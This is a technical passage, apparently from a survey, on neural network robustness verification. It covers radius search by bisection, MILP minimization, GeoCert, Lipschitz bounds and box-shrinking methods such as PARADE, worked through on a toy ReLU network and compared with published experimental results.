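| 3 | 0.563: unknown | 0.563: proof | 0.788: counterexample |
| 4 | 0.506: unknown | 0.619: unknown | 0.731: proof |
| 5 | 0.478: proof | 0.591: proof | 0.759: counterexample |
| Certified so far | 0.478 | 0.591 | 0.731 |

On a square with half-width r, the interval bound on the sum of the two ReLUs is 6r, the linear bound is 5r and the exact maximum is 4r. Each has to stay below 3, so with more calls the three searches approach radii of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75.

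Only the last of these limits is a property of the network. The squares with radii between 0.6 and 0.75 are robust, but linear relaxation cannot prove it, and further bisection does not help. Proving it requires a tighter verifier. When finding the exact critical radius takes too much computation, the certified radius still gives a lower bound and the attack's distance an upper bound. With linear relaxation and the attack above, the critical radius is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

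The gap can be larger on trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact critical radii with the lower bounds of several incomplete verifiers on small handwritten-digit classifiers that had not been trained to be easy to verify. In the ℓ∞ norm, even the best lower bound was less than half the true value, and the gap grew with depth.

The benefit of a better relaxation varies a great deal. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, ran the same radius search with different rules for drawing the lines around each activation function. On a six-layer digit classifier with sigmoid activations, which are smooth and S-shaped, the average certified radius was 0.0302 with the rule from VeriNet, an earlier verifier, and 0.0365 with their own. VeriNet's rule minimizes the area between the two lines, while theirs,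 where possible, makes one line a tangent at the value the neuron takes on the reference input. The smaller area gave the smaller certified radius here, so area is only a rough guide to the final bound. On most of their CIFAR-10 networks, the rules gave almost identical radii. Each average covers only ten images per network.

### The starting range and the precision

Each call halves the range, so bisection needs about log₂((*high* − *low*)/δ) calls, rounded up. Making δ ten times smaller adds only three or four calls. Starting from the distance found by a good attack saves about as many. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, one of the first uses of this procedure, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an attack on an ordinary digit classifier to start the search at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.063. With a precision of 0.001, that takes about 6 calls, compared with 10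 for a search that starts at 1. In the ℓ1 norm, the average starting distance was 7.55, which takes about 13 calls. Each ℓ1 call was also harder because it added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

Searching to a finer precision requires more verifier calls, and with a complete verifier these extra calls are likely to be the slowest, because they test radii very close to the critical radius.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because it may miss that example. Carlini and colleagues measured the gap on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, searching for the nearest example of every wrong class for each image. In the 38 of 90 ℓ∞ searches that finished, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent smaller. The attack follows the gradient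 and can settle in a local minimum. When the researchers started it with a small step towards the true nearest example, it found that example, but random first steps did not help much.

A fixed δ is a poor choice when critical radii differ by orders of magnitude. Some of Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks have average certified radii below 0.001, so a search with a precision of 0.001 could return zero for many images. Their search works on the logarithm of the radius. It starts at 0.05 and multiplies or divides by e until it has one radius that passes verification and one that fails. It then repeatedly tests the geometric mean of the two. After 15 calls, the remaining error is well under one percent of the radius, whether the radius is large or small. Their printed pseudocode returns the radius it would test next. The difference is tiny, but only the last radius that passed has a proof,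 so an implementation should return that one.

### When the verifier gives no answer

A timeout of a complete verifier is harder to handle, because a smaller or larger ball may be easier to decide. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep the range unchanged and try other radii within it. If the range is 0.4 to 0.8 and the call at 0.6 times out, their search tries 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.45, then 0.75, moving closer to the two ends. After any definite answer, it goes back to trying the midpoint.

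If time runs out before the search finishes, the meaning of the result depends on which end of the remaining interval is reported. Carlini and colleagues reported the upper end, the distance to the nearest adversarial example found so far. This is reasonable for evaluating attacks, but it doesn't certify any radius. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the lower end, so every radius it gives is certified.

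Their study also shows how much unanswered calls slow the search. They searched over 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399 for 12 digit classifiers, with a limit of one hour per call. Bisection over 200 values should take at most 8 calls, but it took 12.7 on average and 74 in the worst case because some calls ran out of time or memory. The search used an average of 2.8 hours of processor time per image.

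Testing several radii in parallel reduced the waiting time. With two calls at once, the search divides the range into thirds. If the larger radius verifies first or the smaller one yields a counterexample first, the program stops the other call, because either result settles both radii. Compared with running one call at a time, two parallel calls cut the average waiting time from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used 25 percent more processor time. Eight calls cut it to 4,433 seconds but used 2.7 times as much processor time. With 16, the waiting time rose again because each call had less memory.

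With an incomplete verifier, there is a further complication. True robustness is monotone in the radius, but the verifier's answers need not be. Take a network with one input x, the reference input 0 and the margin

m = 0.15 + ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.1) − ReLU(x).

This margin is never below 0.05, so every radius is robust. Suppose the verifier uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons and CROWN's rule for the lower line of the outer ReLU, whose input lies between −0.1 and r − 0.1. When r is at least 0.2, the rule gives the lower line slope 1, so the two copies of ReLU(x) cancel and the verifier proves m ≥ 0.05. When r is smaller, the rule gives slope 0, the copies do not cancel, and the verifier proves only m ≥ 0.15 − r. The verifier therefore succeeds below 0.15, fails from 0.15 to just under 0.2, and succeeds again from 0.2 upwards. A search that tests 0.18 first will converge to 0.15. The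 result is still sound, since a proof at any radius covers all smaller ones, but the search misses larger radii that the same verifier could certify.

### Minimizing the distance directly

A MILP solver can find the critical radius in one run. Tjeng and colleagues minimize the distance at which some other class scores highest, instead of minimizing the margin within a fixed ball. The constraints that encode the network stay the same. For the ℓ∞ norm, they add one variable t and the constraints −t ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for every feature i, where x is the reference input and x′ the adversarial example, and minimize t. The ℓ1 norm needs one new variable per feature. Neither norm requires additional binary variables.

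For the example network, the program minimizes t subject to |x1| ≤ t, |x2| ≤ t and ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≥ 3. The two binary variables give four cases. With both ReLUs on, the last constraint becomes 4x1 ≥ 3, so t is at least 0.75. With only the first on, it becomes 2x1 + x2 ≥ 3. Since the second ReLU is off, 2x1 is at most x2, so x2 and t must be at least 1.5. By symmetry, t must also be at least 1.5 with only the second on. With both off, the sum is zero and there is no solution. The minimum is therefore 0.75, and the solver also returns an input at that distance, such as (0.75, 0).

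This single run replaces the whole sequence of calls but is usually harder than any one of them. The encoding needs lower and upper bounds for each neuron, and without a fixed ball those bounds have to hold over a larger region. An attack helps here too, because the nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away than the one the attack found. The bounds therefore only need to hold over the ball whose radius is that distance.

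On this task, Tjeng and colleagues' tool was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the verifier that Carlini and colleagues used for bisection. Bosman and colleagues still chose bisection for their 2025 study because it works with any verifier, including whichever is best for a given network. Direct minimization needs a tool built for it. Besides Tjeng and colleagues' tool, Bosman and colleagues mention one other, MarabouOpt, which solves more instances on some benchmarks.

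### Growing a ball across linear pieces

Another direct method starts at the reference input and works outwards. A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes. Within each polytope, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the scores are linear functions of the input. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which explores these polytopes in order of distance from the reference input.

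GeoCert computes the distance from the reference input to each facet, or flat side, of the polytope that contains the input, and puts the facets in a queue with the nearest first. It then repeatedly takes the nearest facet from the queue. If that facet lies on the decision boundary, its distance is the critical radius and the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert moves to the polytope on the other side and adds its facets to the queue. The distance to the facet just taken is always a certified radius, because the search has already covered everything closer, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid result.

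In the example network, all four polytopes meet at (0, 0), so the steps are easier to follow from (−1, 0), where both ReLUs are off. In the ℓ∞ norm, the nearest facets are the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0, both at a distance of 2/3. Crossing either one leads to a polytope with one ReLU on. The next facets, at a distance of 1, lead from these polytopes to the one where both ReLUs are on. The slanted part of the decision boundary is next, at a distance of 5/3. The certified radius grows from 2/3 to 1 and then to its final value of 5/3.

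The method is correct because neighbouring polytopes share whole facets, which Jordan and colleagues prove for ReLU networks. They also show that crossing a facet normally switches exactly one ReLU. The method works for every ℓp norm with p of at least 1. Computing the distance to a facet takes a linear program in the ℓ∞ norm and a quadratic program in the ℓ2 norm, and a polytope can have one facet for every ReLU in the network. GeoCert avoids much of this work by taking an upper bound from an attack and ignoring facets that do not reach into the ball of that radius. ReLUs that are stable on the ball have no facets there. The number of polytopes can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. Jordan and colleagues present the method as a compromise. With a moderate time limit, it gave better lower bounds than earlier methods, even where it did not reach the exact answer.

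### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz bound

The cheapest certificate needs no search at all. A Lipschitz constant L of the margin limits how fast it can change: between two inputs at distance d, the margin differs by at most L·d. If the margin at the reference input is m, it remains positive at every distance below

m/L.

Jordan and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard, but any overestimate gives a sound, smaller radius.

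In the example network, the margin falls fastest where both ReLUs are on. There it is 3 − 4x1, which drops by 4 per unit of distance, so the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is 4 and the certified radius is 3/4 = 0.75, which is exact. Multiplying the constants of the layers is common but gives an overestimate. In the ℓ∞ norm, the first layer can change each hidden neuron by at most 2 + 1 = 3 per unit, and the last layer adds two neurons, so the product is 3 × 2 = 6 and the radius is only 0.5. Interval bounds give the same radius for the same reason.

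Even the best constant can give a poor radius, because it describes the steepest part of the network's whole input range. At (−1, 0) the margin is also 3, so the formula again gives 0.75, but the margin is flat around that input and the critical radius is 5/3. A local constant, valid only within some distance R, can be much smaller, but it certifies nothing beyond R. Fast-Lip, one of the incomplete verifiers in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison, uses local constants, and it too fell far short of the exact radii. Lipschitz bounds are more useful for networks built to have small constants, and as a starting point for other methods. GeoCert uses them to start with a radius above zero and to decide which facets to explore first.

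### Reusing work between radii

In ordinary bisection, each verifier call starts from scratch, even though consecutive calls check the same network on nearly the same ball. Elsaleh and colleagues let a branch-and-bound verifier keep "conflicts", which are combinations of ReLU states (on or off) that the verifier has ruled out for every counterexample in the ball.

In the example network, suppose the verifier tests the square with half-width 0.8. When the first ReLU is off, the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 2.4, so no counterexample in the square has it off. By symmetry, none has the second off. The verifier records both facts and then finds a counterexample with both ReLUs on. If the next call is at 0.7, both facts still hold because the smaller square lies inside the larger one. Only the case with both ReLUs on remains, and the sum there is at most 2.8, which completes the proof.

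A conflict found at a smaller radius may not hold at a larger one. At radius 0.7, the verifier finds that no counterexample has both ReLUs on. At radius 0.8 this is false, because the input (0.8, 0) is a counterexample with both ReLUs on. A verifier that kept the conflict would skip the only case that contains counterexamples and certify a square that is not robust. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore pass conflicts only from larger radii to smaller ones.

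They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, and used a separate logic solver to check every new branch against the stored conflicts. They searched for the critical radii of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, to a precision of 0.001, on 256x2, a network from the verification competition. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The speedup is useful, but more than 800 images remained unsolved.

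Bisection limits the gain from reusing conflicts. After a proof at some radius, all later calls are at larger radii, where the conflicts from that proof cannot be used. Later calls can therefore reuse conflicts only from calls that ended in a counterexample or a timeout. On average, the verifier recorded 107 conflicts per image, and reused conflicts closed a branch or fixed further ReLUs only about eight times.

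Solver warm-starting can also reuse work from a smaller radius at a larger one. Bosman and colleagues (2026) do this with the search tree of a MILP solver. When the radius changes, only constants in the constraints change. The solver's bound at each node is a linear function of those constants, so substituting the new values gives a valid, though possibly looser, bound for the new radius. The solver may have to reopen some closed branches, but it does not have to rebuild the tree.

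They tested this on three small digit classifiers, with pairs of radii at which the network was robust. Warm-starting cut the average time for the second radius by 97 percent on the smallest network, from 538 to 16 seconds, and by 89 and 96 percent on the other two. Warm-starting also solved 170 instances that had previously timed out. For pairs of radii with counterexamples, however, it raised the average time from 142 to 731 seconds. A program could avoid much of this slowdown by running an attack first, since attacks usually find such counterexamples quickly.

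These savings are much larger than those from learned conflicts, but the baseline was also much weaker. The solver, SYMPHONY, is general-purpose and lacks the specialized bounds and branching rules of a modern verifier. Bosman and colleagues chose it because it is open-source and supports warm-starting, and they acknowledge that it is not state of the art. How much α,β-CROWN would gain is an open question.

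### Critical radii over many inputs

A common summary of a network's robustness is the share of test inputs that are robust at one fixed radius, but this share can depend heavily on the radius. In the 2025 study by Bosman and colleagues, one digit classifier was robust on 100 percent of its correctly classified training images at a radius of 0.012, and another on 93 percent. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49 percent and the second on 66 percent. Searching for the largest robust radius of every image gives the distribution of these radii, from which one can read the robust share at any radius.

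For 11 of the 12 conventionally trained networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. The radii also did not differ significantly between training and test images. If this holds generally, a modest sample of searches is enough to estimate how robust a network is on new inputs. But the samples had at most 100 images per network, and a statistical test on so few can miss moderate departures from a log-normal distribution. The pattern also did not hold for most of the networks trained on adversarial examples.

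An input with a large critical radius on one network tends to have a large one on another, but the average rank correlation between two networks was only 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. A radius found for one network is therefore a poor predictor of the radius for another.

For the 12 digit classifiers, missing answers hardly affected the distributions. They left the critical radius less precise than the spacing of the tested values in only 61 of 2,301 searches. On networks for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, complete verification often took too long, and the brackets were much wider. A distribution of certified radii from such networks partly reflects the time limit, and a network can look less robust than it is just because it is harder to verify.

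## Shrinking a region that is too large until it can be verified

A search over the radius always returns a ball or a cube. Another method starts with a box that is too large to verify, often one with unequal sides, and shrinks it until the verifier accepts it, removing as little as possible. The box may enclose a cluster of inputs that an attack has found, or it may come from an optimization that made it slightly too large.

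### Uniform shrinking and uniform scaling

The simplest cut is uniform shrinking, which Dimitrov and colleagues define as changing all lower and upper bounds of the box by the same amount. If feature j ranges from lⱼ to uⱼ, it afterwards ranges from

lⱼ + s to uⱼ − s,

with one number s for all features. A box with a larger s lies inside every box with a smaller one, so binary search finds the smallest s that works, just as it finds the largest radius. A counterexample speeds up the search, because s must be large enough to exclude it. In the box with half-widths 1 and 2 around (0, 0), the input (0.9, 0.3) is 0.1 away from the nearest side, so no s below 0.1 can succeed.

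Uniform scaling multiplies all half-widths εⱼ by the same factor k while keeping the centre fixed. Liu and colleagues use it as the last step of their algorithm for non-uniform boxes, because the optimization can end on a box that just fails the verifier's test. They repeatedly multiply all half-widths by 0.99 until the test succeeds. The resulting box can be almost one percent narrower than necessary in each dimension, which is negligible for any one pixel but can reduce the volume of a 784-dimensional box by a factor of up to about 2,600. A binary search over k would avoid most of that loss. It would also need fewer verifier calls for a box that is far too large, since halving the widths takes 69 multiplications by 0.99.

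If the box is a cube, both methods are the same as a search over the radius. Otherwise they give different results, because shrinking preserves the differences between the widths and scaling preserves their ratios.

Take the box with half-widths 1 and 2 in the example network. Linear relaxation bounds the sum of the two ReLUs by 4a + b, which is 6 here and has to fall below 3. Shrinking by s gives

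4(1 − s) + (2 − s) = 6 − 5s,

which reaches 3 at s = 0.6. A binary search between 0 and 1 fails at 0.5, succeeds at 0.75 and 0.625, fails at 0.5625, and closes in on 0.6. Scaling by k gives 4k + 2k = 6k, which reaches 3 at k = 0.5. The same calculation with the other two bounds completes the table. As before, the certified boxes are slightly smaller than the sizes given.

| Verifier | Half-widths after shrinking | Area | Half-widths after scaling | Area |
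|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.167 and 1.167 | 0.78 | 0.375 and 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.4 and 1.4 | 2.24 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Exact | 0.667 and 1.667 | 4.44 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 4.50 |

Neither method is better in general. With interval bounds and with the exact bound, the symmetric box of largest area is twice as tall as it is wide. The starting box has the same proportions, so scaling it gives the best result. With linear relaxation, the best symmetric box has half-widths 0.375 and 1.5, a ratio of 4. Shrinking removes a larger share of the narrow side than of the wide one, which happens to bring the ratio to 3.5 and the area to within half a percent of the best. The choice of verifier affects the area much more than the choice of method. Going from intervals to linear relaxation to exact analysis raises the area severalfold in both columns.

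### The price of a single amount for all features

Both methods are easy to program and change only one number, but they have a serious weakness: the most sensitive feature determines the cut for all the others. Suppose a classifier with 784 inputs has the margin 0.5 − x1, so that only the first input matters, and every input in the starting box ranges over [−1, 1]. Lowering the upper bound of x1 from 1 to 0.5 would be enough and would keep three quarters of the volume. Uniform shrinking has to use s = 0.5, which halves all 784 widths and divides the volume by about 10²³⁶. Uniform scaling does the same here. Dimitrov and colleagues give this as the reason uniform shrinking produces small regions in practice.

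The loss can also be estimated for an ordinary network. Let wⱼ be the weights of the linear lower bound on the margin that linear relaxation produces, and let D be its shortfall, the amount by which its minimum on the box lies below zero. Shrinking by s raises this minimum by s·Σ|wⱼ|. If the linear function stayed the same, making up the shortfall would therefore require s = D/Σ|wⱼ|. Each of the n features loses 2s of its width, so the total loss is

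2nD/Σ|wⱼ| = 2D/(average of |wⱼ|).

Moving a single bound of the most sensitive feature achieves the same while giving up only D/(largest |wⱼ|) of width, as long as that feature's range is wide enough. If that feature's |wⱼ| is 100 times the average, uniform shrinking gives up 200 times as much width. Half of the width lost to uniform shrinking is unnecessary, because a linear function attains its minimum at one end of each feature's range, and moving the other end doesn't raise that minimum.

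Subtracting the same amount s from every half-width can also reduce a narrow feature to zero width. In the example network, the box with half-widths 0.3 and 2 contains no counterexamples, since the exact maximum of the two ReLUs is 2.6, but the interval bound is 5.2. At s = 0.3, x1 has no width left and the bound is still too high, at 3.4. The program must then either give up or hold x1 at zero and narrow x2 to a half-width of 1.5, which reduces a safe rectangle to a line segment. Uniform scaling stops at half-widths of 0.17 and 1.15, and it never removes a feature completely. Linear relaxation also avoids the problem here, because it needs an s of only 0.04.

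If the reference input is not at the centre of the box, shrinking the box towards its centre may leave the reference input outside. For example, in a box where x1 ranges from −0.1 to 1, a cut of 0.2 excludes a reference input at x1 = 0. Scaling the distances from the reference input to each side instead always keeps it inside.

### Regions made of adversarial examples

Dimitrov and colleagues wanted a better method than uniform shrinking for their system PARADE, whose regions consist entirely of adversarial examples. One of these regions lies near an image of the digit 5 and contains 10²⁸⁴ images, all of which the network classifies as a 3. A conventional attack would report individual images from this region, and a defence that blocks those might not block the others.

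An adversarial region is certified with the same proof as any other region. PARADE takes the wrong class that the attack reached and proves that this class has the highest score throughout the box. This means the margin is positive everywhere, with the adversarial image as the reference input. For the region to count as adversarial, every image in it must also lie within a small distance of a correctly classified original, so that a person would still see a 5.

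PARADE's operations on the box therefore work equally well around a correctly classified input. Only its method for finding the starting box is specific to attacks.

### How PARADE moves each bound separately

PARADE begins by running attacks within a cube of half-width ε around the original image and fitting the smallest possible box around the adversarial examples they find. For changes in pixel intensity, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 2,500 examples from each of two attacks. These examples all lie in the cube, so the box does too. The box usually also contains images that are not adversarial, so PARADE has to shrink it. Dimitrov (2022) notes in *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* that the box can miss part of the true adversarial region if the attacks miss it. PARADE never recovers that part, since it only makes the box smaller.

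It then repeats the following steps:

1. Run the verifier on the current box. Besides its verdict, the verifier returns a linear function L(x) = w·x + β that never exceeds the margin on this box. If there are several other classes, PARADE uses the function with the lowest minimum.
2. Compute the minimum of L on the box. If it is not negative, return the box.
3. Otherwise, call the shortfall D and set p = c·D, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If p is at most a small threshold t, set p to 0.
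4. Find the box inside the current one that has the largest total width and on which L is at least −p everywhere. Go back to step 1.

The search in step 4 is a linear program. Its variables are the new bounds lⱼ and uⱼ, and it maximizes Σ(uⱼ − lⱼ) subject to

Σ max(wⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + Σ min(wⱼ, 0)·uⱼ + β ≥ −p,

while keeping every bound within the old box. The left-hand side is the minimum of L on the new box, because L is lowest where features with positive weights are at their lower bounds and features with negative weights at their upper bounds. The program can move each of these bounds by a different amount, and it has no reason to touch the bounds at the other ends.

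This program can be solved by sorting the features by |wⱼ|. Removing one unit of width from feature j raises the minimum by |wⱼ|, so the way to reach −p while removing the least total width is to cut the feature with the largest |wⱼ| first and go on to the next only when that one has no width left. This is why a few pixels in PARADE's boxes end up with zero width. The log-volume objective for geometric transformations is not linear, and PARADE maximizes it approximately by gradient steps from many starting points.

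The constant c determines how much PARADE relies on the verifier's current bound. With p = 0, the new box needs no further proof, since L is nowhere negative on it and the margin is at least L. But L was computed on a box that is too large, where the relaxation is looser than it will be on a smaller one. A positive p keeps some inputs that L cannot yet certify, in the expectation that the next call will return a tighter function. The improvement can be large. In measurements for their system VeeP, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that for verifiers based on linear relaxation, the provable margin roughly follows an exponential function of the region's diameter. Shrinking a very large box even modestly can therefore remove much of the error.

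None of these choices can produce a false certificate, because PARADE returns only boxes that the verifier has accepted. They affect only the size of the resulting box and the time it takes to find. Each round needs one verifier call and one optimization. PARADE does not need gradients through the verifier, so it also works with verifiers that provide none. Current verifiers still supply the linear lower bound that PARADE needs. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN begins by computing such a bound over a box.

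### PARADE on the example network

Let x1 range over [−1, 1] and x2 over [−2, 2] again, with linear relaxation as the verifier and c = 0.65. The inputs of both ReLUs lie between −4 and 4, so the upper lines have slope 1/2 and the verifier returns

L(x) = −1 − 2x1.

The minimum of L is −3, at x1 = 1. The shortfall is 3, and p is 0.65 × 3 = 1.95. The linear program requires −1 − 2x1 ≥ −1.95, which means x1 ≤ 0.475. It lowers the upper bound of x1 to 0.475 and leaves the other three bounds unchanged, because lowering x1 raises L and L does not depend on x2.

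On the new box, the ReLU inputs lie between −4 and 2.95, and the slope of the upper lines falls from 0.5 to 0.424. The verifier's new function is about −0.396 − 1.698x1, with a minimum of −1.202. The old function would have given −1.95 there, so the tighter relaxation has removed more than a third of the remaining error. With a threshold t of 0.01, the whole run goes as follows:

| Upper bound of x1 | Minimum of L | p | New upper bound |
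|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1.95 | 0.475 |
| 0.475 | −1.202 | 0.781 | 0.227 |
| 0.227 | −0.388 | 0.252 | 0.138 |
| 0.138 | −0.101 | 0.066 | 0.114 |
| 0.114 | −0.024 | 0.015 | 0.108 |
| 0.108 | −0.005 | 0.003, set to 0 | 0.104 |
| 0.104 | 0.006 | certified | |

Without the threshold, the search would never end, because the upper bound would approach 0.106 without reaching it. This limit is the positive solution of 4u² + 9u − 1 = 0, where this verifier's bound is exactly zero. The threshold hardly reduces the area of the final box, which is 4.42, compared with 2.24 for uniform shrinking with the same verifier and 4.44 for uniform shrinking with an exact one.

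Nearly all of this gain comes from leaving the lower bound of x1 where it was. Linear relaxation cannot certify any symmetric box with an area above 2.25, and uniform shrinking had already come very close to that limit. The largest robust box inside the starting box has x1 in [−1, 0.5] and an area of 6. The remaining gap to this optimum is due to the verifier.

Setting p to 0 in the first round is too cautious and removes more of the box than necessary. The constraint becomes −1 − 2x1 ≥ 0, or x1 ≤ −0.5, which shrinks the box to x1 in [−1, −0.5]. Its area is 2, less than uniform shrinking achieves, and it no longer contains the reference input (0, 0). With c = 0.3, the first cut is x1 ≤ −0.05, and the verifier immediately accepts the resulting box, which has an area of 3.8.

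Larger values of c generally give larger boxes but need more rounds. Dimitrov and colleagues measured this on 46 regions of digit images under scaling and shifting:

| c | Regions certified | Median size (lower bound, images) | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 | 10⁵⁹ | 1.6 | 264 s |
| 0.55 | 36 | 10⁵² | 2.9 | 333 s |
| 0.65 | 42 | 10⁶⁴ | 4.5 | 441 s |
| 0.75 | 44 | 10⁶⁷ | 6.7 | 585 s |
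| 0.85 | 44 | 10¹¹³ | 10.6 | 871 s |

The median size may dip at 0.55 only because 11 more regions succeeded there than at 0.45, which changes the set over which the median is taken. Most of the paper's geometric experiments use 0.65 as a compromise between time and the number of regions.

For pixel changes, Dimitrov and colleagues started with c = 0.99 and multiplied c by 0.99 in every round. They prove that each round multiplies the shortfall by at most c if the verifier's function never becomes worse on a smaller box. With c fixed at 0.99, 459 rounds are needed to guarantee that the shortfall falls to one percent of its original size, but with the falling c, about 30 are enough. Their verifier, DeepPoly, does not always meet the condition, for the same reason that its answers need not be monotone in the radius, but they found that it does in most cases.

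### Results for changes in pixel intensity

The main experiment compares PARADE with uniform shrinking. Dimitrov and colleagues took the first 100 test images for each of five networks, three for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10 photographs, and attacked those that the network classified correctly. This gave 194 pairs of an image and a wrong class that the attack could reach. Both methods started from the same box for each pair, and success again meant a region containing more than 1,000 images.

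Uniform shrinking succeeded on 141 of the 194 pairs, and PARADE on 193. In PARADE's one failure, the starting box contained fewer than 1,000 images, so no shrinking method could have succeeded. Uniform shrinking was also slower on every network, averaging about 530 seconds over all 194 pairs, compared with about 275 for PARADE.

PARADE's regions were also larger. On each network, its median region contained between 10⁹⁷ and 10¹⁹³ times as many images as the baseline's. The gain per pixel was moderate, with PARADE allowing a geometric average of 10 to 58 percent more values for each pixel number. The difference in success rate is arguably more important, since uniform shrinking left almost nothing of the region in more than a quarter of the cases.

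PARADE sometimes needed uniform shrinking first. On two of the digit networks, the starting boxes were so large that the verifier's shortfall exceeded 1,000 and PARADE did not converge. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore shrank these boxes uniformly until the shortfall was below 100, and then ran PARADE on the result. This is sensible because the weights of L contain little information about which features matter when the relaxation is that loose. Uniform shrinking still tightens the next bound, and at that stage it is probably as good as a more careful method.

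They also tested whether the regions produce stronger attacks on networks protected by randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. A single adversarial image often fails against this defense because the noise moves the copies out of the adversarial region. An image from the middle of a large region should do better. They measured an attack's strength by the radius of the ball around the attack image in which the smoothed network provably keeps predicting the wrong class. For images from the middle of the uniformly shrunk boxes, this radius was 26 to 59 percent of the radius for images from the middle of PARADE's boxes, depending on the network. For the average single attack, it was 16 to 48 percent. Even uniform shrinking therefore usually produced stronger attacks than the ones it started from.

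A region that has only passed sampling tests gives much less assurance than a verified one. For one combination of rotation, scaling and shearing, Dimitrov and colleagues adapted an earlier sampling method to search for boxes in which at least 90 percent of random samples are adversarial. It found 24 boxes, averaging 95.5 percent adversarial samples. They then examined only the corner of each box nearest the original image, a sub-box one tenth as wide in each dimension. Despite the high rates over the whole boxes, fewer than half of the samples were adversarial in 14 of the 24 corners, and none were in nine of those.

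### Results for geometric transformations

For geometric transformations, where the box has only three or four dimensions, the baseline was uniform splitting, which cuts the starting box into equal pieces and keeps those that the verifier certifies, without shrinking any. The verifier was DeepG, which encloses all the images that a range of transformations can produce and passes this enclosure to DeepPoly. PARADE split its starting boxes into only two pieces and then shrank each one. The baseline used 16 to 40 pieces, which Dimitrov and colleagues chose so that the baseline would take about as long as PARADE or longer.

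Across nine combinations of networks and transformations, uniform splitting succeeded on 33 of 392 regions and PARADE on 356. The gap is far wider than in the pixel experiment, but part of it is due to the baseline. Splitting tightens the relaxation but can only keep or discard whole pieces. With few pieces, nearly every one either contains an image that is not adversarial or is still too large to verify.

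In the example network, the certified area depends strongly on the grid. With four equal slices of the starting box along x1, linear relaxation certifies the two on the left, for a total area of 4. With eight, it certifies five, for an area of 5, which is more than PARADE's 4.42 and takes about as many verifier calls. With eight slices along x2, it certifies none, because each slice still contains inputs with x1 = 1, where the prediction is B. A uniform grid has to cut every direction finely to be sure of cutting the right one, and the number of pieces is the product of the number of slices in each direction. This is feasible with three or four parameters but not with 784 pixels, where halving every range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

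Today a splitting baseline could use many more pieces. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes a verifier that can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor and splits only the boxes it cannot certify. Choosing the pieces better also helps, even without new hardware. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP's adaptive pieces with existing splitting methods, which took twice as long, 58 minutes on average, and still certified less. The result of 33 against 356 is good evidence that shrinking is worth adding to a coarse grid, but much weaker evidence of how PARADE would compare with a modern verifier that splits adaptively.

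### Comparison with a method that also sets separate widths

A comparison with uniform shrinking can show that separate widths help, but not whether PARADE is a good way of choosing them. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore also compared PARADE with an adapted version of Liu and colleagues' algorithm, which gives each feature its own width by following the gradient of the verifier's bound. They used Liu and colleagues' code to train a new digit network with eight layers of 200 neurons, gave both methods the same starting boxes and let each run for about 200 seconds per region. PARADE certified all 84 possible regions, and the adapted algorithm certified 76. The median region size was 10¹⁸⁴ images for PARADE and 10⁴⁶ for the adapted algorithm.

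Per pixel, this is a factor of about 1.5, similar to PARADE's largest gain over uniform shrinking. The gap is a little surprising because Liu and colleagues' method maximizes the volume, which is close to what the image count measures, while PARADE's linear program maximizes the sum of the widths. The gap probably arises because the gradient method has a much harder problem to solve. Small changes to a box can change the verifier's bound a lot, which forces small steps, and Dimitrov and colleagues observed that a bad starting point leads such optimizations to poor local optima. PARADE holds the linear function fixed within each round, which leaves an easy problem that it solves exactly.

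The comparison still favours PARADE in one respect, because Liu and colleagues designed their algorithm to find boxes centred on a given input, and PARADE's designers adapted it to cut down a box full of attacks. The two methods may also have used different verifiers, since Liu and colleagues' method needs bounds with gradients and PARADE does not. The result is at best suggestive for boxes around ordinary test images.

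### What makes a uniform baseline fair

Nearly every paper on non-uniform regions reports how much larger they are than uniform ones. This figure is meant to measure the benefit of a more flexible shape, but it can easily be affected by other differences between the two methods.

The verifier is the most important of these. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared MaRVeL, which uses a MILP verifier, with Liu and colleagues' method, which uses linear relaxation. On seven fully connected networks, the average diameter of MaRVeL's boxes was 5.2 times as large. To separate the causes, they also searched for the largest uniform cube with each verifier, using 15 steps of binary search. The cube from the MILP verifier was 3.3 times as large as the one from linear relaxation, and on all seven networks it had a larger average diameter than Liu and colleagues' non-uniform box. MaRVeL's boxes were on average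 only about 2.2 times as large as the cubes from its own verifier, so the factor of 5.2 greatly overstates the benefit of separate widths.

Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem in their own experiments by using the same bounds for uniform and non-uniform regions. Across ten image classifiers, the geometric mean half-width of the non-uniform regions was 1.05 to 5.2 times that of the uniform ones. The benefit of a non-uniform region therefore depends heavily on the network.

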